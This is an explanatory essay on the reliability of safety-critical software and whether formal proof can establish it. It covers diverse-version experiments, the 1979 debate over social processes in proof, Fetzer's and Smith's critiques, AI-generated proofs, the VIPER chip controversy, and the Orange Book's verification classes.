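Programs from both universities failed on the same inputs, so taking the same classes does not explain the shared failures. Some parts of the problem were easy to get wrong. For example, students could check whether three points lie on a straight line by testing whether the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case.

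Suppose, for example, that 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a random tenth of the hard inputs and on no others. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. If failures were independent across all inputs, two versions would fail together on one input in a million. Here they fail together on one in 10,000, a hundred times as often.

Knight and Leveson were cautious in their conclusions because they had studied one problem, the programs were at most 1,004 lines long, and most of the students had less than a year's experience outside their degrees. They concluded that the gain from multiple versions might be smaller than the theory predicted, not that the method was useless. Some supporters of the method attacked the work anyway, and Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli report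 that other researchers' experiments confirmed the finding.

Some evidence does support using diverse software versions. According to Littlewood and Rushby (2009), in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Airbus flight controls with diverse software had flown for an enormous number of hours with apparently no critical failure, and experiments suggest that the average benefit can be considerable. But nobody can work out the benefit for a particular system in advance. Experiments also cannot show that versions fail independently at the very low failure rates that matter most for safety. If versions failed together once in ten million hours, a test lasting 100 years would probably miss it.

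### Can a proof fill the gap?

The failure of testing does not imply that proof will succeed. A proof does not yield a failure rate either. If one of its assumptions is false, the program may fail constantly or almost never, and the proof gives no way to tell which. Butler and Finelli concluded that no experiment can show whether formal verification or multiple versions is better at these levels of reliability.

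Littlewood and Rushby call software perfect if it will never fail. An assessor who doesn't know whether a program is perfect can assign a probability that it is. A proof, together with a simple design and a clean test record, is a reason to make that probability high.

The idea grew out of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, which has two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. It has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it is perfect. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so someone could conceivably claim that it had no design faults.

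Call the complex system A and the simple one B. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a given demand, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect. The reactor is in danger only if A fails and B fails too, which can happen only if B is imperfect. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does. Then

P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B

Multiplying the two probabilities is valid here, although it was not for the students' programs. The same input can make two programs more likely to fail, but whether B is perfect does not depend on the input. Once the assessor has fixed the two probabilities, learning that A has failed on this demand does not change the probability that B is perfect. If A fails once in 1,000 demands and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the two fail together at most once in 100,000 demands.

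Both systems could still share a mistake, such as a misunderstanding of what the reactor needs. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for common causes, which makes the bound roughly C + p_A × p_B. British nuclear guidance recommends that assessors claim no less than 10⁻⁵ for C, so even a flawless proof of B cannot bring the total below 10⁻⁵. Yet Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that the protection system of a reactor proposed for Britain was required to have a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per demand.

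Perfection is also useful for a single program that will be in service for decades. If a program has a 90% chance of being perfect, it has at least a 90% chance of never failing, however long it runs. Littlewood and Strigini's fleet of 1,000 aircraft would fly about 100 million hours in 30 years. At a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the fleet would also have about a 90% chance of avoiding the failure in that time. So over the life of the fleet, a 90% chance of perfection gives about the same assurance as meeting the billion-hour target.

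The danger lies in the other 10%, because an imperfect program might fail in its first week. Testing and early service can help with this. Suppose the program has run for T hours without failing, and that if it is imperfect, its failure rate is λ. The probability that it fails in the next t hours is

0.1 · e^(−λT) · (1 − e^(−λt)) / (0.9 + 0.1 · e^(−λT))

Nobody knows λ, so a cautious assessor picks the value that makes the result worst. Even then, the program has at least a 97% chance of surviving another T hours and at least a 93% chance of surviving another 10T. For the observer with no prior knowledge, the figures were 50% and 9%. The chances stay high because a high failure rate would probably have caused a failure already, and a very low one is unlikely to cause one soon. Later researchers developed this worst-case reasoning under the name conservative Bayesian inference. It suits aircraft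 well because a new type enters service a few at a time, and each year without failures supports a forecast for the next year's somewhat larger fleet.

Testing and use in service can show that a high failure rate is unlikely, while a proof gives grounds for thinking that the rate may be zero. This argument holds only while the software and its use stay the same, and a good record can end abruptly. Telephone switches in the United States reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

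The weak point is the 90%. A track record could justify it. If a method has succeeded in all n projects so far, and the assessor had no view beforehand, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which reaches 90% after eight successes. But success here means that the software is perfect, which nobody can observe directly. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems yet existed. In 2011 they complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often "proved" properties turned out to be false.

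People who prepare assurance cases tend to avoid such numbers. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 of them for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* and found that they preferred qualitative methods, such as peer review and deliberately looking for reasons the argument might be wrong.

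## What did critics say a proof could not establish?

A proof can justify confidence that a program will never fail only if people have good reason to believe the proof and it proves what matters. From the late 1970s, critics questioned whether proofs could meet these conditions. Three American computer scientists argued that nobody could have good grounds for believing a long proof about a program. Later critics granted that such a proof might be sound, but objected that it was about an abstract program or a simplified model, not a physical machine or the real world.

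### Proofs that nobody reads

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, began by arguing that a written proof is not enough to make mathematicians believe a theorem, because many proofs turn out to be wrong. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ, and it stood for eleven years before another mathematician found a fatal flaw. More recently, an American and a Japanese group had produced proofs of contradictory results about the same topological object. The groups exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's. The Japanese group backed down only when a third group's proof supported the Americans.

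On this account, mathematicians come to believe a proof after it is written, as colleagues listen to it, referees read it, and others restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it in their own proofs. Each use is another chance to find a mistake. Mathematicians still describe their subject this way, and one told Quanta Magazine in *Why Mathematical Proof Is a Social Compact* (2023) that proofs gain acceptance by the standards of a community.

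De Millo and colleagues thought program proofs would get no such treatment, because they are long without being deep. Of a typical one, they wrote, "Nobody is ever going to read it." They imagined a programmer who feeds a 300-line program into an automatic verifier and gets back a 20,000-line proof and the word "VERIFIED". The programmer would have to take this on faith, and might then remove safeguards that had seemed necessary before. They called this the Titanic effect and thought they could already see it in Euclid, a programming language for verified programs. Its designers had made no special provision for handling errors while a program runs, because they held that verified programs should not have any.

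Critics expected a program verifier always to output "NOT VERIFIED", since every large program is imperfect. They also did not think proofs of small programs would add up to proofs of large ones. Real systems are full of patches, error messages and special cases (the payroll of the French railways needed more than 3,000 pay rates), and their specifications can change daily.

Dijkstra had read an earlier version, from a conference in January 1977, and called it "a very ugly paper". In *A political pamphlet from the Middle Ages*, he replied that proofs had greatly increased people's confidence in particular programs, and that researchers in the field did read and discuss one another's work. The critics had made program proofs look unfit for discussion by describing them as long and ugly, with 66 lines of proof for each line of program (roughly 20,000 to 300). Dijkstra thought a mathematician's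 job was to find theorems with concise proofs and to avoid needless formal manipulation.

In November 1979 the journal that had published the paper printed a set of letters, *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). Most of the writers were delighted with the paper. One business manager was glad to learn why he did not need to look for proofs of his company's programs. Richard Hill, who had worked on statistical software for ten years, could not recall one case where a proof would have helped. In Hill's experience, coding errors were usually easy to fix, and the really expensive mistakes were in the specifications.

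Leslie Lamport, then at SRI International, compared testing programs to checking geometrical theorems by drawing diagrams, which was all anybody could do before Euclid. In Lamport's view, a program not shown to be correct and an unproved theorem are both conjectures, however many tests or diagrams support them, and a journal should publish a conjecture only if it is exceptionally interesting. The issue that carried the critics' paper also contained two pages of rules for programs submitted to the journal, which covered matters such as indentation but required no demonstration of correctness. Lamport did not insist on formal proofs, but wanted programmers to convince readers the way mathematicians do, a standard the critics themselves had recommended.

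W. D. Maurer of George Washington University answered the paper point by point. To show that people do get excited about program proofs, he described a colleague who could not work out why a program that sorts 100 numbers always finishes. The program compares the number at position I with the next one. If they are in order, it moves forward one place. If not, it swaps them and moves back one place, or forward if it is already at the start. Because the value of I can rise or fall, it cannot serve as the steadily decreasing quantity needed to prove termination.

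Maurer had left and was a mile down the interstate when the answer came: count U, the number of pairs anywhere in the list that are in the wrong order. Maurer drove back to tell the colleague. A little experimenting then gave the quantity 2U − I + 99, which falls on every pass:

| What the pass does | Change in U | Change in I | Change in 2U − I + 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No swap, moves forward | 0 | +1 | −1 |
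| Swaps, moves back | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Swaps at the start, moves forward | −1 | +1 | −3 |

U is at least 0 and I is at most 99 when a pass begins, so the quantity can never be negative and the program must stop.

De Millo and colleagues replied that Maurer had enjoyed the problem because the program was short and clean. They asked whether anyone would think as hard about a report generator deep inside a company's accounting package. Their reply seems fair, and they had already granted in their paper that people read proofs about algorithms.

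Maurer had a better argument about unreadable proofs. Programmers trust compilers without reading the machine code they produce, and might come to trust a verifier without reading its proofs. Maurer also offered to prove a two-page cheque-writing program correct for about $10,000, and admitted that this was poor value.

### What became of the predictions

In August 2026, renewed interest in verification led Gavran to revisit this dispute in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*. Gavran attributes the renewed interest mainly to AI coding. AI agents write programs that people do not fully understand, so people need some other assurance, and the agents also make proofs much quicker to produce.

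Verifiers have since accepted serious programs, which critics predicted would never happen. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), researchers had a proved C compiler, CompCert, by 2005. In the same year Georges Gonthier completed a machine-checked proof, about 60,000 lines long, of the four-colour theorem, which critics had used as an example of a theorem with a faulty proof. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

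De Millo and colleagues also considered full automation "out of the question", partly because formal proofs are so long. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook roughly estimated that people would need 132,800 hours to formalise OpenAI's 166-page proof about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI verified the proof in Lean in 17 hours.

The critics were right about the length of proofs, though, and Dijkstra was too optimistic. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's proof of the xv6 kernel has about 240 lines of Rocq for each line of the kernel, more than three times the ratio that Dijkstra called a caricature. The proof is this long partly because AI agents wrote most of it and it covers the compiled code, but nobody is going to choose to read 1.6 million lines.

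Helwer (2026), in *The changing role of finite-state model checking*, describes theorems about system correctness as "shallow but broad", almost as the critics did, but draws the opposite conclusion. Proofs that need many tedious steps and little deep mathematics suit a machine, so engineers can now pay a company for a proof, and it matters little that the proof is incomprehensible if they trust the proof system. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, adds that it does no harm if an AI model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject it. The critics wrongly assumed that only human readers could give anyone grounds for believing a proof.

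The critics were also too pessimistic about changes. They saw no reason why a proof should carry over to a program that differed by a single line. Maurer pointed out that a program with a main part and n subroutines needs n + 1 proofs, each of which relies only on the specifications of the other parts. A programmer who rewrites one subroutine without changing its specification has to redo only one proof. This helps much less if the specifications change every week.

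*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) argues that outsiders must still review the definitions, the models and the prover itself, though not the proofs. Keles argues that people trusted CompCert and seL4 because other experts had reviewed them and built on them, and because the researchers' reputations were at stake, yet both had bugs. The way they earned trust is very close to the social process that De Millo and colleagues thought impossible, except that the experts examined the meaning of the theorems instead of every step of the proofs. Keles thinks people should drop the phrase "formally verified software" and name the properties they have proved, and guesses that AI has multiplied the volume of software described this way by a thousand. If the guess is anywhere near right, expert reviewers cannot keep up.

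In a later comment on the *Letter to the Editor*, Lamport credited the 1979 paper with excellent observations. But he objected that the paper offered a choice between sensible engineering with no verification and an unrealistic kind of verification that only naive people advocated, though he conceded that there had been quite a few such people.

### The program and the machine

The philosopher James Fetzer thought that De Millo and colleagues had reached the right conclusion for a weak reason. Their argument depended on researchers' social habits, and it would fail if researchers began to read one another's program proofs. In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), Fetzer looked for an obstacle that would remain even if those habits changed.

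Fetzer argued that the word "program" can mean either a logical object written for an abstract machine or a physical process running on a computer. People can prove theorems about the logical object, but the effects of the physical process depend on chips, wiring and a power supply. People learn how these behave by observation, which cannot make a prediction certain.

Hoare's triple {x = 4} x := x + 1 {x = 5} can illustrate the difference. It is certain for an abstract machine, because the rules define what := does. Applying it to a laptop requires the further premise that when the laptop carries out the instruction, the number it stores is one larger than before. An engineer can test that premise repeatedly but cannot deduce it from logic. Fetzer accepted that a proof could include such premises, but its conclusion would then be no more certain than they are.

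Ten computer scientists, including Nancy Leveson, Peter Neumann and Susan Gerhart, called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" in a letter to the journal that had published it. They said he had attacked a parody of their work, since no serious researcher claimed that proof could guarantee what a physical machine would do. Fetzer replied that their letter showed the intolerance of religious zealots.

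The ten had a point, since Hoare had made the same exception in 1969 that Fetzer insisted on. Hoare had looked forward to proofs covering the program, the compiler and the hardware design, which would allow predictions with a confidence "limited only by the reliability of the electronics". But outsiders could easily get a different impression. In *Program Verification: Public Image and Private Reality* (1989), John Dobson and Brian Randell contrasted what specialists understood with what they told the public. This difference soon mattered in the dispute over VIPER, a British chip whose sellers advertised it as proved. Critics still make the same complaint. According to *formal methods and llm generated mathematical proofs* (2026), some claims about verified systems "would make soap powder manufacturers blush".

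In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), the logician Jon Barwise treated the quarrel as an example of a general problem in applied mathematics, the temptation to confuse a model with the thing it represents. Suppose an engineer proves that a beam will carry a certain load, using equations that treat the steel as uniform. Other people can check the mathematics at a desk, but they have to examine the steel to find out whether it is uniform. Fetzer was right that the proof cannot settle the second question, but that does not make the proof useless, since engineers still calculate loads.

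The gap between model and machine has practical consequences. In MacKenzie's count, physical faults and disturbances caused more deaths than software errors did, and proving a program correct does not prevent them.

Researchers now respond to Fetzer's objection mostly by listing their premises, as seL4's developers do, and by trying to rely on fewer of them. The researchers at Anthropic, like the xv6 team, reasoned about compiled code, so they did not have to trust a compiler. Keles notes that proofs about compiled code for Linux still rely on assumptions about how the processor behaves and how Linux runs a program. Such assumptions can be false. The xv6 team found that its processor description was wrong and could correct it, but no proof could establish that a particular chip matched the description.

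### The specification and the world

Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher, wrote *Limits of Correctness in Computers* (1985) for a congress of physicians who opposed nuclear war. The paper begins with an air-defence computer that mistook the moon for missiles. A program could meet its specification and still make this mistake if the people who wrote the specification had not considered the moon.

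Smith argued that every specification rests on a model of the world, and that every model leaves things out. But the computer acts in the world itself, including the parts the model omits. Logicians have a well-developed theory of how programs relate to models, but nobody has a comparable theory of how models relate to the world. A proof of "correctness" therefore establishes only that two descriptions agree, and Smith suggested calling it a proof of relative consistency.

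De Millo and colleagues had raised a related difficulty in 1979. They argued that because people's requirements are informal and programs are formal, there must be an informal step between them. In one of the letters that year, Joshua Turner of the insurer Penn Mutual Life added that a machine-readable specification is really another program, with its own errors, so a verifier can only compare one program with another. De Millo and colleagues replied that if the specification was the more reliable of the two, there was no reason to write the other program.

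A proof cannot show that the specification itself is right, and this matters more when the specification is long. The specification for a sorting program needs only two conditions: the output is in ascending order, and it contains the same items as the input. Anyone can check these in a minute, and they apply to every sorting program, however intricate. They do not tell a computer how to sort, so somebody still has to write the program. A specification for the French railway's payroll program would have to include all 3,000 pay rates. A proof could show that the program used those rates, but someone would still have to check each one against the railway's agreements with its staff.

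Most advocates of proof accept Smith's point, and some had accepted it before Smith made it. Maurer wrote in 1979 that there are two kinds of correctness, "only one of which can be proved", because nobody can prove what users want. He admitted that he and most others in the field had thought otherwise until a couple of years earlier. Kleppmann expects that as AI automates proof, defining the right specification will be the hard part.

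They conclude that proof and review serve different purposes. Even a perfect specification doesn't help if the program departs from it, and a proof rules that out. Reviewers can then spend their time on the specification, which for many programs is much shorter than the code. Writing the specification can also be useful in itself, as Dominic Chan found at Darlington.

Reviewers have to look for omissions in particular. If the sorting specification lacked its second condition, a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. Feng and Sergey (2026), on their blog *Proofs and Intuitions*, checked AI-written specifications by property-based testing, which generates many inputs automatically and checks whether a stated property holds. They found that 10% of the specifications in leading benchmarks for verified code were too weak. Some flaws are harder for a tool to find. *Verified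 but Vacuous* (2026) describes an automatic check that a proof refers to the specification at all, but this check will pass a specification whose central condition is defined as "true", which every program satisfies.

These methods can find a missing condition if someone, or some tool, has an idea of what the program should do. They would not have prevented the moon error unless somebody had thought of the moon. Wrong requirements have caused several well-known accidents, and people who accept Smith's argument have good reason to keep hardware interlocks even on a machine whose software they have proved correct. Keeping the interlocks would also protect them from the Titanic effect.

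### Two meanings of "proof"

Some of these people were arguing about different kinds of proof. In *Mechanizing Proof* (2001), MacKenzie distinguishes two. In ordinary mathematics, a proof is an argument that convinces experts. In formal logic, it is a sequence of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule exact enough for a machine to apply. Dijkstra and De Millo both cared about arguments that people can follow, but they disagreed about whether proofs of real programs could ever be like that.

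De Millo and colleagues' main objection applies to proof as a convincing argument, since an argument can't convince people who don't read it. The objection has much less force against a mechanical proof, which depends more on a reliable checker than on readers. But people then need a reason to trust the checker. Harvey Abramson asked in a 1979 letter whether anyone would believe a verifier that had verified itself. People come to trust checkers much as they come to trust theorems, after many others have used and criticized them. That process is also fallible. Helwer links to an August 2026 postmortem on a bug in a proof system's kernel, the core that checks the proofs.

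Experts can be convinced by a proof that is wrong. When researchers used a machine to check a published proof about synchronising clocks, which Lamport had co-written, they found that it was faulty. A mechanical proof, however, may not help its users understand why the program works. According to *Epistemic Value of Proof*, an informal proof's value does not come from the possibility of turning it into a formal one. A railway that only wants to know whether two signals can conflict may not miss that understanding, but the engineers who have to redesign the system later probably will.

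Fetzer's objection applies equally to both kinds of proof, because neither can show that a chip matches its description. Smith's objection also applies to both, but it is more serious for mechanical proofs. Someone who reads an argument about a missile-warning program knows what the program is for, and might notice that the argument doesn't account for the moon. A proof checker doesn't know what the program is for, so when AI agents write both the program and its proof, the people who read the specification may be the only ones who could notice such an omission.

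## What happened when a chip was sold as mathematically proved?

In the late 1980s Charter Technologies, a small British company, sold development tools for VIPER (Verifiable Integrated Processor for Enhanced Reliability), a microprocessor it advertised as proved to meet its specification. John Cullyer led a design team of three that developed the chip at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a Ministry of Defence laboratory in Malvern. By mid-1991 two groups of specialists had rejected the claim of proof, and Charter had sued the ministry and gone out of business.

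In a foreword to the *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* by Brock and Hunt (1991), John Kershaw, another member of the team, explained why the laboratory wanted its own chip. Designers were putting ordinary microprocessors into systems on which lives depended, but the chips were not specified well enough or made accurately enough for that. Revisions of a chip with the same part number could even behave differently. VIPER was deliberately simple, with few instructions and no interrupts (signals that make a processor break off one task to do another). It stopped if it met an unknown instruction, an arithmetic overflow or a memory that did not respond. A later version could run in pairs that halted if their results differed.

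### Four descriptions of one processor

Nobody in the 1980s could prove directly that VIPER's logic gates carried out its instructions correctly. So the team described the processor at four levels and planned to prove that each level matched the one above, much as in refinement.

| Level | What it describes |
|---|---|
| A. Top-level specification | How each instruction changes the memory and the registers (small internal stores) that a programmer can use |
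| B. Major-state machine | The phases of an instruction, such as fetching it, doing arithmetic and reading memory |
| C. Block model | The main units, such as the instruction decoder and the arithmetic unit, and how they connect |
| D. Gate-level design | The logic gates that the manufacturers would put on the chip |

Cullyer linked A to B with a pencil-and-paper proof that took three weeks. RSRE then hired Avra Cohn of Cambridge University to repeat the work with HOL, a proof assistant. Cohn (1987) described the resulting proof in *A proof of correctness of the Viper microprocessor*. According to MacKenzie, it took six person-months to set up and ran to more than a million inferences.

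The extra work exposed mistakes. VIPER is supposed to fetch an instruction, check that it is legal and then carry it out. In the team's version of level B, the processor checked the previous instruction instead of the one it had just fetched. So levels A and B did not match, and Cullyer's proof that they did was wrong. Cohn corrected level B and completed the proof. The manufactured chips did not have this fault, because the team had written level B only to make the proof easier and had not used it to design the chip.

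Cohn's proof was fully formal, but it established little. The same expression represented the arithmetic unit in both levels, so HOL could complete the proof without evaluating what the unit did. The proof would still have succeeded if that expression had subtracted where it should have added.

Cohn next considered linking B to C, gave that up for technical reasons, and tried to link A to C directly. This made the finished proof irrelevant to the main argument. The new task was also much harder, because RSRE had specified the block model partly in formulas and partly in a diagram. Cohn had to turn the diagram into logic, and she sometimes guessed from the names of lines which ones belonged together. In her first attempt she swapped two of the names, then deduced plausible-looking results from the faulty description. She noticed the mistake only later, while looking through the description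 unsystematically.

Cohn then derived what the block model does for every type of instruction, and proved that she had left none out. By May 1988 this part alone had taken more than seven million inferences. In *Correctness properties of the Viper block model*, Cohn (1988) called the proof partially completed because nobody had yet shown that these results agreed with level A.

HOL had no library of theorems about strings of bits from which to prove that the block model and the top-level specification give the same answer for addition, though a person can see this in a minute. The block model adds two 32-bit numbers to get 33 bits, then keeps the lowest 32. The top-level specification first lengthens each number to 33 bits by copying its leading bit, then adds them to get 34 bits and keeps the lowest 32. The answers are the same because copying the leading bit adds either 0 or 2³² to a number,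 which cannot affect the lowest 32 bits of the sum. With 4-bit numbers, for instance, 1011 + 0110 gives 10001 by the first method and 100001 by the second, and both leave 0001.

Cohn sent the results to the designers, who found no obvious errors, but she judged some of the additions, subtractions and comparisons "neither obviously correct nor incorrect". Finishing the work would have required the missing library, more money and perhaps a close knowledge of the design, and she described its research interest as "dwindling".

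### From blocks to gates

Pygott, the third member of the team, checked the link from C to D by simulation, using a method called intelligent exhaustion. An AND gate outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 1, so a gate with 20 inputs has 2²⁰, or about a million, cases to test. But a single 0 makes the output 0 whatever the other inputs are. A simulator that can treat an input as "unknown" therefore needs only 21 tests: one for each input set to 0 with the rest unknown, and one with every input set to 1. If the tests cover every case, the simulation is as good as a proof.

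RSRE ran more than 6,000 patterns on VIPER and found errors in the early designs that ordinary simulation would almost certainly have missed. But as Brock and Hunt pointed out, nobody had proved that the patterns covered every case. The method also fails on large arithmetic circuits, since the carry from a 32-bit addition would need about 2³⁴ patterns, or 17 billion. So the team divided the arithmetic unit into eight 4-bit slices, checked those, and relied on ordinary engineering arguments for the logic that joined them.

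Level C contained another gap, between two versions of the block model. Cohn worked from one in a logical language, while Pygott's simulations used one in ELLA, a hardware description language. Somebody had translated one into the other by hand, and no theory existed for proving that they meant the same. *VIPER project*, a retrospective in NASA's archive, traces most of the project's problems to such gaps between formalisms.

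Even a complete chain of proofs from A to D would not have covered some of what made VIPER attractive. The top-level specification assumed that nobody resets the processor and that memory always responds, so no proof against it could show that VIPER stops safely when its memory fails, which was one of the chip's safety features. The specification also did not define signed numbers, so a programmer could not use it to prove that a program adds two of them correctly.

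### "The mathematically perfect chip"

At the end of 1986, Cullyer and Pygott wrote that they had used formal methods "to prove that gate-level realisations conform to this top-level specification". They said in the same paper that parts of the proof were unfinished, but other accounts soon left this out. New Scientist called VIPER "the mathematically perfect chip", and The Engineer reported that mathematics had shown it to be free of design faults. RSRE's director, Nigel Hughes, described it as the first commercial microprocessor "with a proven correct design", according to an Independent article reprinted in RISKS Digest (1991). In its brochure of December 1987, Charter promised "a proof that the chip conforms to" its specification, when the only finished machine-checked proof linked A to B.

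Cohn objected publicly in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, quoting the brochure alongside an advertisement in which another firm claimed a proof of the gate-level design. She wrote that the advertisement's claim could be called false, because no formal proof had come close to the gate level, and that the brochure's was loose at best, because nobody can prove anything about a physical chip. Cohn feared that buyers would take such statements to mean that the design could not fail, which in a nuclear power station "could have catastrophic results". She wanted anyone who used the word "verified" to say which levels the proof connected, which behaviours it left out and what it assumed.

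Part of this repeats Fetzer's objection, but Cohn had evidence from the project that Fetzer lacked. The proofs had uncovered errors in the models that the chips did not have, which was lucky for VIPER but also meant that the manufacturers were working from different documents. The chips could equally have had errors that were absent from the models, and no proof about the models would have revealed them. Cohn's guess, which she called inexpert, was that a design verified only at an abstract level was not yet significantly safer than any other for very hazardous uses.

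NASA, which had agreed to collaborate with Britain on aerospace research, commissioned a separate review from Computational Logic, a company in Austin, Texas. Its reviewers, Bishop Brock and Warren Hunt, interviewed the designers and Cohn's group in April 1989. They accepted only the link from A to B as a completed formal proof. They judged that VIPER had been "extensively simulated and informally checked", as good engineers would do with any chip, but not formally verified.

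Rivalry can't explain the review's verdict, although Computational Logic was something of a competitor. Hunt had designed and verified his own processor, and the review compares VIPER unfavourably with that processor's successor throughout. But Cohn, whose work RSRE had paid for, had already reached much the same conclusion, and Cullyer wrote "agreed" repeatedly in the margins of a draft. In his foreword, Kershaw conceded that the proof was incomplete where it concerned computer arithmetic, but he remained confident in the chip because of careful informal argument, simulation and tests.

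### Few customers and a lawsuit

VIPER sold badly, and MacKenzie gives several reasons unrelated to the proof. Engineers were reluctant to give up familiar processors, even ones with known bugs, for a new chip that needed new software. VIPER was also too simple and too slow for many jobs, and government policy did not allow the Ministry of Defence to insist on it. In April 1988, according to Hansard (1988), the official record of Parliament, a defence minister expected to see VIPER in critical equipment from the early 1990s, but by early 1991 only one defence project had adopted it.

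The one civilian customer was Teknis International Railroad Systems in Australia, which was using VIPER in an A$12 million system to control signals and level crossings. Teknis learned of the criticisms 18 months after starting work. In July 1990 Computer Weekly reported that Teknis was threatening to sue for misrepresentation. *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS* (Windley, 1990) passed the article on to other users of HOL. Marconi, one of the manufacturers, had no commercial orders and was cutting back while it waited for the ministry to say what anyone could guarantee about the chip. The ministry called the dispute "a matter of interpretation of the words". Charter complained that it had not seen Cohn's May 1988 report until mid-1989, although RSRE had received a copy.

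In January 1991 Charter sued the ministry in the High Court for negligent misrepresentation. It alleged that nobody had proved the design, that Charter had therefore wasted money and staff time, and that the ministry had misled it about the size of the market. The ministry denied the allegations and required Charter to put up £75,000 as security for the ministry's legal costs. Charter stopped trading on 2 May, before the case came to court. Its managing director, Digby Dyke, blamed the losses both on VIPER and on the ministry's refusal to renew other, unrelated contracts.

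If the case had gone ahead, a judge might have had to decide what counts as a mathematical proof. Three weeks after Charter's collapse, the minister, Kenneth Carlisle, answered a parliamentary question from the MP Tam Dalyell, who had asked whether the ministry would accept full responsibility for any death caused by a VIPER design error in its own systems. Carlisle replied that this would depend on the law (Hansard, 1991). He acknowledged a debate "among theoreticians" about whether VIPER was proved, but said that the team had verified it "by the best methods available" and that nobody had found an error in its design. No safety-critical system under the ministry's control was using it.

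Carlisle was probably right that no other commercial microprocessor had been checked so carefully. The claim of "the best methods available" is harder to accept, because Hunt's group had proved its own processor correct from the gates to the instructions in a single logic, with one program checking every step. The absence of known errors in VIPER is encouraging, mostly because of the simulation and analysis it went through. Its clean service record meant very little because so few chips were in use.

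### A broader sense of proof

After the lawsuit ended, Martyn Thomas, head of the software company Praxis, defended the claim that VIPER was proved. Thomas argued that if only derivations in a theorem prover count as proofs, then most of mathematics is unproved. Thomas accepted the less formal standard that mathematicians use, calling it "good enough for engineers in other disciplines." Reserving the word "proof" for fully formal work, Thomas argued, would waste the word and risk overselling that work.

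Thomas was right about overselling. The million-step proof from A to B was the most formal part of the VIPER project, but it gave almost no assurance about the arithmetic. The informal simulations found real errors in the gates. A buyer who looked only for machine-checked proofs would have missed the more useful evidence.

But his defence does not justify the advertisements, because even an informal proof has to be complete, and VIPER's was not. Nobody had shown, even informally, that Pygott's patterns covered every case, and for some arithmetic instructions Cohn could not tell whether the results were correct. Only Cullyer's link had a complete informal proof, and that proof was wrong. Cohn also reports that the designers themselves understood "verification" to mean complete, formal proof in an explicit logic, so the critics were applying the designers' own standard.

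MacKenzie (1991), in *The fangs of the VIPER*, saw the controversy as a fundamental disagreement about the meaning of "proof". Thomas and the reviewers did disagree about that, but the main parties to the technical dispute mostly agreed with each other. Cohn, Brock, Hunt and Cullyer all accepted that the chain had gaps, and Kershaw did not dispute it. The trouble came from selling the chip before anyone had closed the gaps, and describing it in words that gave buyers no way of knowing the gaps existed.

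Others soon did much of the missing work. By 1993 Wai Wong at Cambridge had written up a formal verification of VIPER's arithmetic unit, and another group had verified the processor again by combining a theorem prover with automatic analysis of its circuits. They called their paper "A virtuoso performance becomes routine practice". A few years after the lawsuit, Windley told a mailing list in *Re: The Pentium chip wasn't verified* that graduate students with no verification experience were learning to verify processors as complex as VIPER in a single semester.

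## What happened when defence ministries required proof?

Charter had counted on the Ministry of Defence to create a market for VIPER, but the market never appeared. The US Department of Defense had already tried to create a market for proved systems by publishing a standard, the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, which its computer security centre issued in August 1983. It became known as the Orange Book after the colour of its cover. Computer makers could submit products, and government evaluators would assign each one to a class. The table adds up yearly figures from Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015). These figures count some products more than once because evaluators examined several versions.

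| Class | Main addition | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users can protect their files from one another | 1 |
| C2 | Records that make each user accountable | 32 |
| B1 | Secrecy labels that the system enforces | 28 |
| B2 | A formal model of the security policy | 6 |
| B3 | A core simple enough to analyse and test thoroughly | 5 |
| A1 | A formal specification of the design, checked against the model | 4 |

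### What an A1 developer had to prove

From class B1 upwards, a system had to enforce the two secrecy rules that had made security kernels a good subject for proof. A program may read a file only if the program's level is at least as high as the file's, and may write to a file only if the file's level is at least as high as the program's. Suppose a program at level s reads a file at level a and then writes to a file at level b. The first rule gives a ≤ s and the second gives s ≤ b, so a ≤ b. The data therefore cannot reach a less secret file, however many programs pass it along.

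The standard, which the Department of Defense (1985) reissued as binding on all its branches, required A1 developers to write the policy as a mathematical model and prove that the model was consistent and sufficient to support the policy. They then had to write a formal specification of everything the security-enforcing part of the system did, including its error messages and any hardware it relied on. Next they had to show that the specification agreed with the model, using formal methods where tools existed and informal arguments elsewhere.

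The last link, from the specification to the code, needed only an informal argument, so a coding error could still break a rule that the developers had proved for the design. The class was accurately named "Verified Design". A 1982 draft had included a still higher class, A2, which required proof down to the source code. In the published version, A2 became a section on future work because most of it was considered beyond the technology of the time.

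A1 developers also had to use formal methods to look for covert channels, which are ways of passing information that the two rules don't block. For example, a secret program could fill the disk to signal a 1 and leave space on it to signal a 0. An unclassified program that tries to create a file then receives one bit, although neither program has accessed the other's files. Developers had to estimate how fast each channel could leak data and justify any they left open.

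### A market that never came

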